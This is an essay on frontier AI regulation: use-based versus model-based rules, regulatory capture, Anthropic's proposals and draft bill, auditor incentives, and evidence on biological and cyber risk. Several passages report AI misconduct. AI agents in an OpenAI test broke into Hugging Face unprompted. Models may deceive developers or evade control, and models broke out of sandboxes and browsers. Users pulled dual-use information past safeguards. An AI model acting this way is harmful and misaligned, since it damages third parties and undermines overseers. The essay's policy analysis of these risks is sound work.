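In "AI as Normal Technology" (April 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect it to transform the economy over decades. Researchers can improve a model quickly, but turning it into a product and reorganising work around it takes longer. Factories took about 40 years to get the full benefit of electric motors, because owners had to redesign whole buildings. A hospital can't hand over diagnosis to a new model as soon as it comes out, because doctors, insurers and medical regulators want evidence first. If AI spreads this slowly, governments have time to deal with its harms through the agencies that already supervise hospitals, banks and airlines.

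Narayanan and Kapoor also explain why a developer is badly placed to prevent misuse. Suppose a criminal wants an accountant to open an infected attachment, and asks a chatbot for a polite email reminding a client about an invoice. Nothing in his request distinguishes it from ordinary office work. The attachment, the false return address and the long list of recipients make it an attack, and the email provider can check these but the lab cannot. They conclude that safety is not a property of the model, and that the main defenses belong in email filters, browsers and operating systems.

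Existing law punishes many harmful uses of AI. A lender that rejects applicants because of their race breaks the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, whether a clerk or a model made the decision. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) want special rules for large developers, but even they point out in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that identity fraud and the distribution of child sexual abuse material are crimes with or without AI.

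Narayanan and Kapoor also think that restricting powerful models makes society more fragile, because defenders lose access to them. An incident in July 2026 gives this some support. During an internal OpenAI test of hacking ability, a large group of AI agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. Hugging Face wanted a model to help analyse the attack, but the safeguards on Anthropic's Claude models blocked that kind of work, according to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*. The company used GLM, a Chinese open-weight model, instead.

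The two authors have since clarified how much regulation they would accept. In a guide to their essay, published in September 2025, they explained that "normal" doesn't mean trivial or predictable. "AI 2027" presents a scenario in which AI overtakes human beings within a few years, and two months after the guide its writers issued a joint statement with the two authors. Both groups agreed that transparency, auditing and incident reporting are beneficial, and that if someone built and deployed a very strong general AI in the near future, it would not be a normal technology. At least in this version, the use-based position therefore counts much more against licenses and powers to block a model than against disclosure laws such as SB 53.

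### The cost of regulating every user

Ball is a policy analyst who joined the White House science office after writing the paper, and Ramakrishnan is a law professor. They argue that use-based rules can be as burdensome as rules on models, and are often much more so. Use-based rules affect developers indirectly, by raising the cost of using AI so that fewer customers buy it. One of the two bills they examine is Texas House Bill 1709, which legislators considered until March 2025.

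The bill covered AI systems that play a substantial part in important decisions about people, such as hiring, lending, insurance and medical care. It placed duties on developers, distributors and the companies that used these systems. Companies using them had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, write an assessment of the system's impact, and tell people when they were dealing with AI. The bill exempted small businesses, but a regional trucking company that used software to rank job applicants could still have needed its own assessment, as could a hospital and a credit union using the same model for other purposes.

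This is expensive because there are so many users. If 20,000 companies in a state each spent $10,000 a year on such paperwork, the total would be $200 million. If ten labs each spent $5 million on safety reports, the total would be $50 million. These figures are invented, but Ball and Ramakrishnan put the number of American frontier developers at only five to ten. The Texas legislature dropped the bill and passed a much narrower one, which mainly forbids a few intentional misuses and regulates the government's own use of AI.

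This is a good reply to a legislature that wants to impose new duties on every user, but it is less effective against Narayanan and Kapoor, who would rely mostly on sectoral regulators and existing laws. Prosecuting a fraudster under those laws adds no paperwork for honest companies. The Texas bill also dealt with discrimination, which the state laws on frontier models leave out, so neither kind of law could replace the other.

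### Harm before any use

A rule about uses can't apply until someone uses the model. Ball and Ramakrishnan think any dangerous properties a model develops, such as a tendency to deceive its developers, would probably appear during training, before there are any customers. Other dangers have little to do with a model's properties. A spy could steal a new training method, or an employee could sabotage the systems a lab relies on for safety. Only the developer can prevent these things, and outsiders may not find out about them unless the law makes the developer tell them.

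The attack on Hugging Face was a harm of this kind, since it happened during an evaluation and the model was not on sale. American computer crime law mostly punishes people who intend to break into a system, but nobody had asked the agents to attack Hugging Face. A defender of general law can say that no new category is needed, because people can already sue a company for negligence if its experiment damages their property. Sacks also relies on this kind of liability, and thinks the prospect of paying for a serious cyberattack already gives labs a strong reason to be careful.

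Whether lawsuits are enough depends on the kind of harm. In "Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety" (1984), the economist Steven Shavell compared the threat of being sued after an accident with safety rules meant to prevent one. The threat of lawsuits works well if a company knows more about a danger than any regulator, because it makes the company use what it knows, but it works badly if the damage could exceed everything the company owns or if victims may never find out who caused it. Frontier labs know more about their models than officials do, which favors liability. But no lab could pay for the damage from an epidemic, and investigators might never learn which model had helped the person who started it.

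Liability and policing how AI is used can therefore deal with most of the harm it does, including fraud, discrimination and limited damage to property. They leave a gap for very large harms and for what happens inside a lab before release. How much that gap matters depends on how dangerous the models are.

### How a rule can protect the companies it regulates

George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, argued in "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971) that an industry usually acquires its regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Most people had assumed that governments regulate an industry to protect the public from it. But a government can also give companies subsidies, fixed prices and barriers against new competitors, which they can't get in a free market. Stigler pointed out that the Civil Aeronautics Board had not let a single new airline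 start flying major American routes since its creation in 1938.

Stigler tested the theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Railways wanted low limits because heavy trucks competed with them, while farmers who owned trucks wanted high ones. States with many farm trucks tended to allow heavier vehicles. Limits tended to be lower where railways carried freight over short distances, in direct competition with trucks. States officially set the limits to prevent damage to roads, and road quality did affect the limits, but so did the strength of the interested parties.

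The industry often wins because each member of the public loses too little to bother learning about the rule. In 1976 Stigler's colleague Sam Peltzman revised the theory to recognize that politicians also need consumers' votes, so an industry rarely gets everything it wants.

A fixed cost, one that is the same for every lab, burdens a small lab more than a large one, as in the licensing example in the previous section. It can even leave the large lab better off. Suppose a new lab expects to earn $10 million a year, and an established lab would lose $30 million a year in profit to it. The government then introduces a rule that costs each covered lab $15 million a year.

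| Yearly result | No rule | Rule for every lab | Rule with an exemption for small labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| New lab's profit | $10 million | A loss of $5 million, so it never opens | $10 million |
| Established lab's compliance cost | $0 | $15 million | $15 million |
| Profit the established lab loses to the new one | $30 million | $0 | $30 million |
| Established lab's total loss | $30 million | $15 million | $45 million |

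The established lab does better under a rule that applies to every lab than under no rule, even though the rule costs it money. It can therefore sincerely complain about the cost and still gain from the rule. If small labs are exempt, the established lab would prefer no rule.

Something similar happened after the EU's general data protection law took effect in May 2018. Economists Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied the outside technology services, such as advertising and analytics, that more than 27,000 websites used. A week after the law took effect, the websites were using 15 percent fewer of these services for European visitors. They were more likely to drop small suppliers, so the market became about 17 percent more concentrated, with Google and Facebook gaining share. Most of the effect had disappeared by the end of 2018, though it lasted in advertising.

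That law covers companies of almost every size and industry, rather than one class of firms. Stigler's theory is thus a warning about regulation in general. One of the main ways to avoid the problem is to exempt small firms, which is itself differential treatment.

### Amodei's first essay and the reply from Sacks

Sacks accused Anthropic in October 2025 of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). The dispute became much sharper on September 12, 2026, when Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for labs to slow down. Amodei argued that AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, so it could advance faster than people's ability to understand and control it. He also thought that agents like those in the Hugging Face attack, but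 more capable, could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage within 6 to 12 months.

He proposed that each lab first give outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's, and Anthropic promised to do this at once. Labs in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law prevented this. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind all expressed support.

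Sacks replied on September 13 in a post that Townhall (2026) reprinted. "You guys are the frontier," he wrote. He argued that OpenAI and Anthropic had a duopoly, so they could slow down whenever they liked without a regulator, an antitrust exemption or evaluators to police competitors who were further behind. He said that METR, which Amodei had named as an example of an evaluator, was too closely connected with Anthropic's investors and staff to be independent. He said the labs would earn goodwill for a later conversation about regulation if they slowed down on their own, but if they didn't, everyone would know that this was "just another bid for regulatory capture".

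Sacks's reply is inconsistent on one point. He told the labs to stop asking for relief from antitrust law, but he also said that the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence was for them "to agree not to build it". Courts treat agreements between leading competitors to hold back a product with suspicion, and a safety motive may not make such an agreement legal. In National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low prices would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the defense because antitrust law doesn't let competitors decide among themselves that competition is bad for the public. Each lab could slow down alone, but it would risk losing customers to the other.

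*The American Conservative* goes further and calls the plan a cartel. It compares the antitrust waiver that Amodei wants for safety discussions to the National Recovery Administration of the 1930s, which let industries coordinate with government approval. It also says railway companies once lobbied for published rates because these would expose any railway that secretly cut its prices. Embedded evaluators could likewise expose any lab that broke an agreement to go slowly. The magazine argues that the labs lose a lot of money on training, and that a common slowdown would let them spend less without fear that a more aggressive rival would overtake them.

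The railway comparison shows that the details of a rule matter. As the previous section explained, Narechania and Sitaraman want dominant cloud companies to publish their prices to help smaller rivals. A common safety standard that anyone can check may protect the public, but a common limit on output can raise prices even if its purpose is safety. An antitrust exemption limited to safety information, like the one Winter and Bullock propose, would therefore be much safer than one that let labs jointly decide when to release new products.

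### The second essay

On November 30 Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles for a federal law. They would apply to companies with models at or near the frontier. Mynavi News (2026) gives the details:

1. Labs must assess a model's risks before they start training it, use it internally or release it, and must disclose serious incidents.
2. A government agency, or outside testers that it has approved, must test and audit models. The authorities can block one that poses an unacceptable risk.
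3. Independent evaluators must have access similar to an employee's.
4. A lab must wait 60 to 90 days before it uses a much more capable model to improve the next one, and the agency can extend the wait.
5. Models that reach certain levels of capability must meet matching safety standards, or the authorities can stop their training or use.

Amodei wrote that federal law should mostly set a minimum that states can exceed, and that complying with it should not protect a lab from lawsuits. In a passage quoted by thezvi, he responded to the suggestion that labs should simply slow themselves down by writing that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) had made almost the same point against Amodei in September, asking why a company that was winning the race should have a say in its speed.

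Anthropic announced at the same time that it had delayed training its next model from November to January. It also began a trial of waiting 14 days before using a frontier-advancing model to develop its successors. By the test Sacks had set, this counts somewhat in Anthropic's favor, because it slowed down before any law required it. The six-week delay is short, though Amodei called it "very substantial" in an industry where the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

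The waiting period could help or hinder the leading labs, depending on which models it covers, so it may not fit Stigler's pattern. If it applies only to models that advance the industry's frontier, it slows the leader and gives followers time to catch up. If it applies to any model that is much better than the same developer's last one, followers have to wait too, and the leader keeps its position. Amodei's outline allows either version, so the choice would fall to whoever drafts the law.

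Other critics found the plan too weak. Representative Greg Casar repeated his call for a ban on AI too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

### The draft bill

Six weeks before the second essay, Politico reported that Anthropic was showing members of Congress its own draft bill. The bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm above the casualty or damage threshold in the state laws. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* adds that the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could block a model, and it would need an order from a federal judge in Washington. Labs could pay the evaluators who checked them, as long as the payment didn't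 depend on the result.

The bill would also override state rules on public risk disclosures, outside audits and incident reports, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. That would remove much of what California, New York and Illinois have enacted.

Safety advocates reacted angrily to the bill. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter post *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* collects their responses. Ramakrishnan called the bill "astonishingly bad". Nathan Calvin, a lawyer who works on AI safety, objected most that states would lose the power to suspend a dangerous model while the federal power that replaced it would be very hard to use. The Commerce Department would have to show that nothing else could prevent the catastrophe, and the judge would have to consider the harm to the developer. Alex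 Bores, a New York politician, noted that Anthropic's June framework had opposed overriding state law without a rigorous federal system. He considered the bill weaker than the framework and, in some places, weaker than existing state law.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, was less critical. He called the bill "pretty reasonable" and thought other labs had done less, but he considered it weaker than the FRONTIER Act in its emergency powers and in officials' power to write further rules. He suggested a reason other than profit, which was that a president who disliked a particular lab could most easily abuse those powers. Anthropic had reason to worry about this, since the government had banned it from the Pentagon in February and forced it to suspend its newest models in June.

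Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, defended the draft as an early translation of the June framework and said the company had taken the damage threshold from California law. In his statement, which appears in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, he promised to revise the section on state laws and agreed that the bar for blocking a model "can't be so high that the power never gets used". The second essay then went further towards the critics' position, asking for a federal minimum that states could exceed.

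Sacks attacked the same bill for the opposite reason. *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) reports that he wrote on October 17 that some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. The bill set its compute threshold at 10^25 operations, and Sacks said leading models take about 100 times as much, according to *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (EconoTimes, 2026). He warned that a start-up adapting an open-weight model of that size would presumably have to follow all the rules.

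Stigler's theory allows for both complaints. A large company can gain from strict rules that its smaller rivals can't afford to follow, or from weak rules that replace stricter ones. The bill's text better supports the complaint about weakness, because the bill would have replaced specific state duties with a narrow federal power. But Bullock's explanation is also plausible, and a lab that fears unfair treatment has a legitimate reason to want a judge involved. Congress could address that concern by letting officials suspend a model for a few days and requiring a judge's approval for any longer suspension.

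### Who would gain

Everyone in this dispute, including investors in start-ups, would gain from winning it, but as the second section explained, that doesn't refute their arguments. The charge of regulatory capture needs better evidence than the fact that Amodei runs an AI lab. The best evidence is who is exempt from the rules, what the rules cost, and which companies fought them.

The exemptions for smaller developers count against the charge. The three state laws spare these developers the heavier duties, and Anthropic's June framework would exempt them too. It would cover only developers that use more than 10^25 operations to train a model and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. The start-up that Sacks describes would be exempt unless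 it met one of the financial tests. His objection would be right if Congress kept the compute threshold but dropped those tests.

Costs are harder to judge, because the laws are new. The disclosure laws probably cost little for labs that already write safety reports. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic prepared a framework for SB 53 in addition to the safety policy it actually uses, which suggests that labs can satisfy the law with paperwork. Embedded evaluators could cost much more. *The American Conservative* reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as one. That is $200 million a year, or 40 percent of revenue for a lab that has just reached the $500 million threshold. A lab that size would presumably need far fewer evaluators, but even a tenth of the price would be 4 percent of its revenue. Adding that cost all at once could discourage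 labs from growing past the threshold. Legislators can avoid this by phasing in the duties.

Large AI labs have a mixed record of supporting special rules. In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made frontier developers take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties and let the state sue them for damages if they didn't. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, Anthropic gave a late and qualified endorsement, and the governor vetoed it. It is hard to see the bill as favoring large companies when three of the largest opposed it. SB 53 required less. The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law* reports that Anthropic endorsed it before it passed, and the company later backed the New York and Illinois laws. OpenAI also came to accept the three states' approach, as noted in the first section. Large labs have tended to support laws that mostly require disclosure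 more readily than laws that expose them to heavy damages or a shutdown. That pattern is more consistent with a fear of strict rules than with a plan to keep out start-ups.

Meta's opposition to regulation doesn't fit the idea of a united cartel. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly told Trump in a private call that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea, according to Ramzanali and Lenhart. Meta also put $65 million into politics before the midterm elections, much of it to resist regulation, and later took back $25 million. If regulation simply favored big companies, Meta should have welcomed it.

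A defender of the capture charge can answer that the proposed laws would benefit only part of the industry. In 1983, the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman described how a company can profit from a rule that raises its own costs if the rule raises its rivals' costs more. OpenAI and Anthropic already do much of the testing that the proposed laws require, so the laws would add little to their costs, while a large lab that had done less would have to catch up. *The American Conservative* suggests that open-weight models are the real target, because they put pressure on the prices of closed ones.

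A safety rule is supposed to cost more for companies that have neglected safety, just as a law requiring brakes would be expensive only for a carmaker that sold cars without them. Unequal costs are therefore evidence of regulatory capture only if the required tests do little to reduce danger, or if a rule includes requirements that an open-weight developer can't meet and that the dangers of its model don't justify.

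### A FINRA for AI

Hassabis proposed his self-regulatory body in the summer of 2026 as a middle way between leaving the labs alone and creating a new agency. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella praised the idea. In finance, brokers who deal with the public generally have to join FINRA by law, and their fees pay for it. FINRA writes rules, inspects its members, and can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, approves its rules and hears appeals.

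Critics of the proposal disagree about whether it would be too weak or too strong. Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, thinks self-regulation can be only a small part of a larger system. Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, finds little evidence that FINRA has policed brokers adequately even with SEC oversight, and expects an AI version with no agency overseeing it to do worse. Courts also require government oversight. In Alpine Securities v. FINRA (2024), a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably can't expel a member before the SEC has reviewed the decision, because that would give a private body the final say over whether a company can stay in business.

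Sacks thinks the proposed body would be a government regulator in disguise. He calls it a "DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans wait in line for driver's licenses, and predicts that models would wait in a queue for approval while China moved ahead. In 1992, Congress addressed a similar queue for drug approvals by letting the Food and Drug Administration charge drug companies fees to hire more reviewers, in return for target dates for finishing reviews. Reviews became much faster, but critics have complained ever since that the agency depends on money from the companies it judges.

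Steele and Sacks both describe FINRA's dependence on a government agency. An AI version would need compulsory membership as well as the statutes and public oversight discussed in the previous section. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so no single broker can control it, but a body for frontier labs might have only six members, and two or three of them could dominate it. Outsiders would therefore need a majority on its board, and smaller developers and open-weight developers would need seats of their own.

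### Choosing and paying the auditors

Anthropic's draft, the Illinois law and the FINRA model all have labs pay for their own supervision. Bullock pointed out that the draft didn't require auditors to be licensed. Without licensing, he argued, auditors would compete to offer the least troublesome audit at the lowest price. Banning payments that depend on the result wouldn't stop this, because a lab could still hire a more lenient auditor the following year.

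The Indian state of Gujarat had the same problem with pollution audits. Factories chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit. In a 2013 paper, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan described an experiment with 473 factories that tested a different system. In the treatment group, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

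A government could copy the main features of the experiment, although factory emissions are easier to measure than the dangers of an AI model and few organisations are qualified to evaluate frontier labs. It could charge every covered lab a percentage of its revenue, put the money in a common fund, and assign evaluators at random from a licensed list. Charging a percentage would remove most of the fixed cost that makes regulation a barrier to entry. Random assignment would stop officials from sending the harshest evaluators to a lab they disliked.

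## How much danger frontier models add

Even an evaluator whom no lab can influence has to measure marginal risk, which is the danger a model adds beyond what existing sources already make possible. A model that explains how to grow a virus adds little danger if a library book explains it just as well.

### A formula for added harm

The simplest estimate multiplies three numbers:

added expected harm = number of attempts × change in the chance of success × harm of a success

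The formula condenses a framework for judging open-weight models that Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues proposed in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). Its six steps, listed in *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), are to specify the threat, estimate the risk that exists without the models, examine existing defenses, present evidence of the risk the models add, consider how hard it would be to defend against that added risk, and state the remaining uncertainty. Kapoor and colleagues found that researchers who disagreed about misuse had often studied different steps under different assumptions. They thought the research then available on threats such as cyberattacks and biological weapons was too limited to show how much risk open models added.

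Suppose, using invented numbers, that ten groups try to start an epidemic over a decade. Each has a 1 percent chance of success without AI, and each epidemic would kill 100,000 people.

| Situation | Attempts | Chance of success | Deaths per success | Expected deaths | Added by AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 10 | 1% | 100,000 | 10,000 | – |
| AI helps attackers | 10 | 1.4% | 100,000 | 14,000 | 4,000 |
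| AI also doubles the number of attackers | 20 | 1.4% | 100,000 | 28,000 | 18,000 |
| AI also helps doctors halve the deaths | 20 | 1.4% | 50,000 | 14,000 | 4,000 |

In the second row, the formula gives 10 × 0.004 × 100,000, or 4,000 deaths. In the last two rows, AI changes more than the chance of success, so the added deaths are the total with AI minus the total without it. Most of the added deaths in the third row come from the extra attackers, and no test of a model's biological knowledge can measure how many of them there will be.

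Nobody has a good estimate of how many people would attempt a biological attack. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* quotes David Manheim, who founded a research group on long-term risks, as saying that the first thing to ask about terrorism is "why there is so little of it". Few people want to kill at random, and those who do rarely have the training. People who work on biological risks worry about exceptions such as Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that released sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995 and killed 13 people, according to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026). AI could matter most to highly motivated groups like that, which don't have enough skill.

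How much danger a frontier model adds also depends on what it is compared with. A legislator deciding whether to regulate frontier labs at all should compare a world with their models to one without them. An official deciding about a single release should compare the new model with those already available, including open-weight ones, and will usually find a smaller difference. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with existing tools.

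### What a laboratory trial found

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) compared how novices performed in the laboratory with and without AI models. The researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area with almost no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants had eight weeks to complete tasks that together resemble the production of a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology, so refusals by those filters can't explain the result.

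Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 percent). In the AI group, 69 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 percent in the internet group, but even that difference was not quite statistically significant. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

This is strong evidence that the chatbots of mid-2025 could not turn almost anyone into a virus maker, but much weaker evidence that they made no difference. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it, but the tasks turned out to be far harder. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of finishing.

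Hong and colleagues therefore pooled all five tasks in a statistical model, after they had seen the results. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. If the same ratios applied to the invented epidemic, the effect of AI would range from preventing 2,600 deaths to causing 16,200. The ratios probably don't apply so directly, because an attacker also has to obtain materials, set up a laboratory and spread the virus, which the trial didn't test. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters judged a human-caused outbreak only twice as likely if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as successful.

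The reason AI helped so little is now in dispute. One explanation is tacit knowledge, the feel for laboratory work that comes only from doing it. If that is the obstacle, better chatbots won't remove it soon. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went back to the participants' notebooks and chat records and found a simpler explanation: the models had often given bad advice. In one task, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA before joining them. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen correctly, but many of them had ordered several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had tried a combination and a method that could have worked, and 12 of those (41 percent) succeeded. That figure may overstate the group's manual skills, since people who choose correctly are probably more able in other ways too,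 but it suggests that the tacit-knowledge barrier is lower than it first appeared.

Rodriguez and colleagues, who work at the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and the RAND research institute, also report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes. But better advice doesn't guarantee better results in the lab, and nobody seems to have published a randomised laboratory trial with 2026 models. Most of the newer work is done on computers. For example, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November, describes a benchmark of how well models interpret raw experimental data, but doesn't compare people with and without AI.

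AI has a large effect on how well novices do computer-based biology tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. About 90 percent of participants had little trouble getting dual-use information out of the models despite the safeguards. On a difficult virology test, novices with AI scored 28 percent, while recent models working alone scored 55 to 61 percent, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. The novices were evidently poor at getting the models' best answers, but people could get better at this as they become used to working with AI.

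### The labs' ratings for biology

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model with "CB-1" capabilities could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A "CB-2" model could replace the rare experts a team would need to develop a new one.

In June 2026 Anthropic judged that its Mythos 5 model reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September it also placed a new version, Mythos 5.1, below CB-2, "with some uncertainty".

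The company reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.2 in November. The model's system card, the document a lab publishes about a new model's tests, describes an exercise in which expert teams had 16 hours to work on a demanding scenario with the model's help. thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes the results. Graders estimated that experts would have needed 15 working days to produce the same reports without the model, up from 8.4 days for an earlier Anthropic model. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model evidently saved the experts a lot of time but did not give them a plan that was likely to work.

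The developer made these findings about its own product, under a definition it can change. In the spring Anthropic rewrote the CB-2 threshold. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the old version described help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", while the new one requires a model to stand in for world-leading specialists throughout a weapons project. Anthropic called the change a clarification, but it reads like a higher bar. Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, agrees that Mythos 5.2 falls short of CB-2 but complains that nobody outside the company knows what score would have been enough.

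A rating also describes what a model could do, while the actual risk depends on whether the safeguards are on. In August Anthropic disclosed that its bioweapon filters had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). Nothing suggests that a contractor was trying to build a weapon, but the lapse lasted about 11 months at a company that considers biology one of its gravest dangers.

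Evidence of real attempts to develop biological weapons with AI is thin, and it too comes from the labs. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) reports that Anthropic blocked scientists who had used its models "in ways that could support biological weapons development". Their work may have been legitimate, since vaccine research often looks the same. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* finds no public evidence that an AI system acting alone has ever started a bioweapons project or made a pathogen.

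In biology, the only direct measurement suggests that models add modestly to the danger from novices, but it is out of date. The added danger from trained people may be larger, because they can spot a model's mistakes. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* points out that experts can use AI agents to try far more designs than before. A single successful attack could kill so many people that even a small increase in its probability justifies requiring labs to test their models and report the results. That small increase does not yet justify keeping a model off the market on biological grounds, unless that model's test results are much worse than those published so far.

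### Attacks on computer networks

The first number in the formula is very different for cyberattacks. If criminals make a million attempts a year on small companies, one extra success per hundred attempts means 10,000 more break-ins a year.

The best independent measurements come from the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests models before and after release. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes the institute's April 2026 test of that model on a simulated company network. A complete attack takes 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. It got stuck on a second network modeled on an industrial plant.

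A month later the institute tested a newer version of the same model. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that it finished the first network in 6 of 10 attempts and the second in 3 of 10. With only ten attempts each time, the rise from three to six on the first network could be luck. The success on the second is less likely to be luck, because no model had completed that network before. The institute had estimated in November 2025 that cyber abilities were doubling every eight months, and in February it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that the newest models had exceeded even the faster estimate, though it was unclear whether this was a trend or a single jump.

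The simulated networks were easier to attack than many real ones because nobody was defending them and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms. The testers had also told it to attack and given it access to the network. The AI Security Institute concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems by itself, but couldn't say whether well-defended ones were at risk. Quinn, writing for the Scottish technology site Digit, took this to mean that Anthropic's claims were still undecided. That is fair for banks and power companies, but a small business with weaker defences, such as a dental practice with an old server, has less reason to be reassured.

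For well-defended systems the main evidence comes from the labs. On August 7, in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber abilities in GPT-6 Astra, a model it had not yet released. On September 1 it confirmed the rating, the first it had given at that level. A model is Critical if it can do either of two things without human help:

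- find unknown flaws in many well-protected, important systems and turn them into working attacks
- plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra got a perfect score on a public test of turning known software flaws into attacks. OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra did much better on it than OpenAI's previous model, and used two flaws that nobody had reported. OpenAI is passing those two to the software's maintainers, who can check at least that part of the claim. In separate work with human experts, Astra also broke out of a hardened browser.

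OpenAI restricted Astra's most powerful cyber tools to a small group of testers, and Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) notes that the safeguards may also stop legitimate work. When OpenAI's testers tried to trick Astra into giving forbidden help, it refused 91.5 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, which leaves about one request in twelve for the other safeguards to catch.

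Ratings from different labs can't be compared directly. Anthropic did not put Mythos 5.2 in its highest cyber category, which requires fully autonomous operations with new attack methods. Anthropic and Astra's developer define their categories differently and choose their own tests, so the labels alone don't show that Astra is in a different class from Mythos 5.2.

Defenders use the same models, so attackers could gain less from them or even end up worse off. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) quotes Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, who said that each round of work with Claude had left "fewer, subtler bugs to find" in the Firefox browser. Mozilla is a partner of Anthropic and so not a neutral source, but it can count the bugs found in its own software. It is also a big software company with skilled engineers,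 the kind of defender most likely to benefit. Many hospitals and town councils take months to install available patches, and attackers with a capable model can use that time to exploit the flaws.

The evidence of added danger is stronger for cyberattacks than for biology, because an independent body has directly measured models' hacking ability. But nobody has shown how many more attacks have succeeded as a result of that ability, or whether defenders will benefit more than attackers after a few years. Requiring labs to test models for hacking ability and control access to the strongest tools is justified now. A permanent ban on such models would be hard to defend while they are also among the best ways to find security flaws.

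### Harm from the labs' own work

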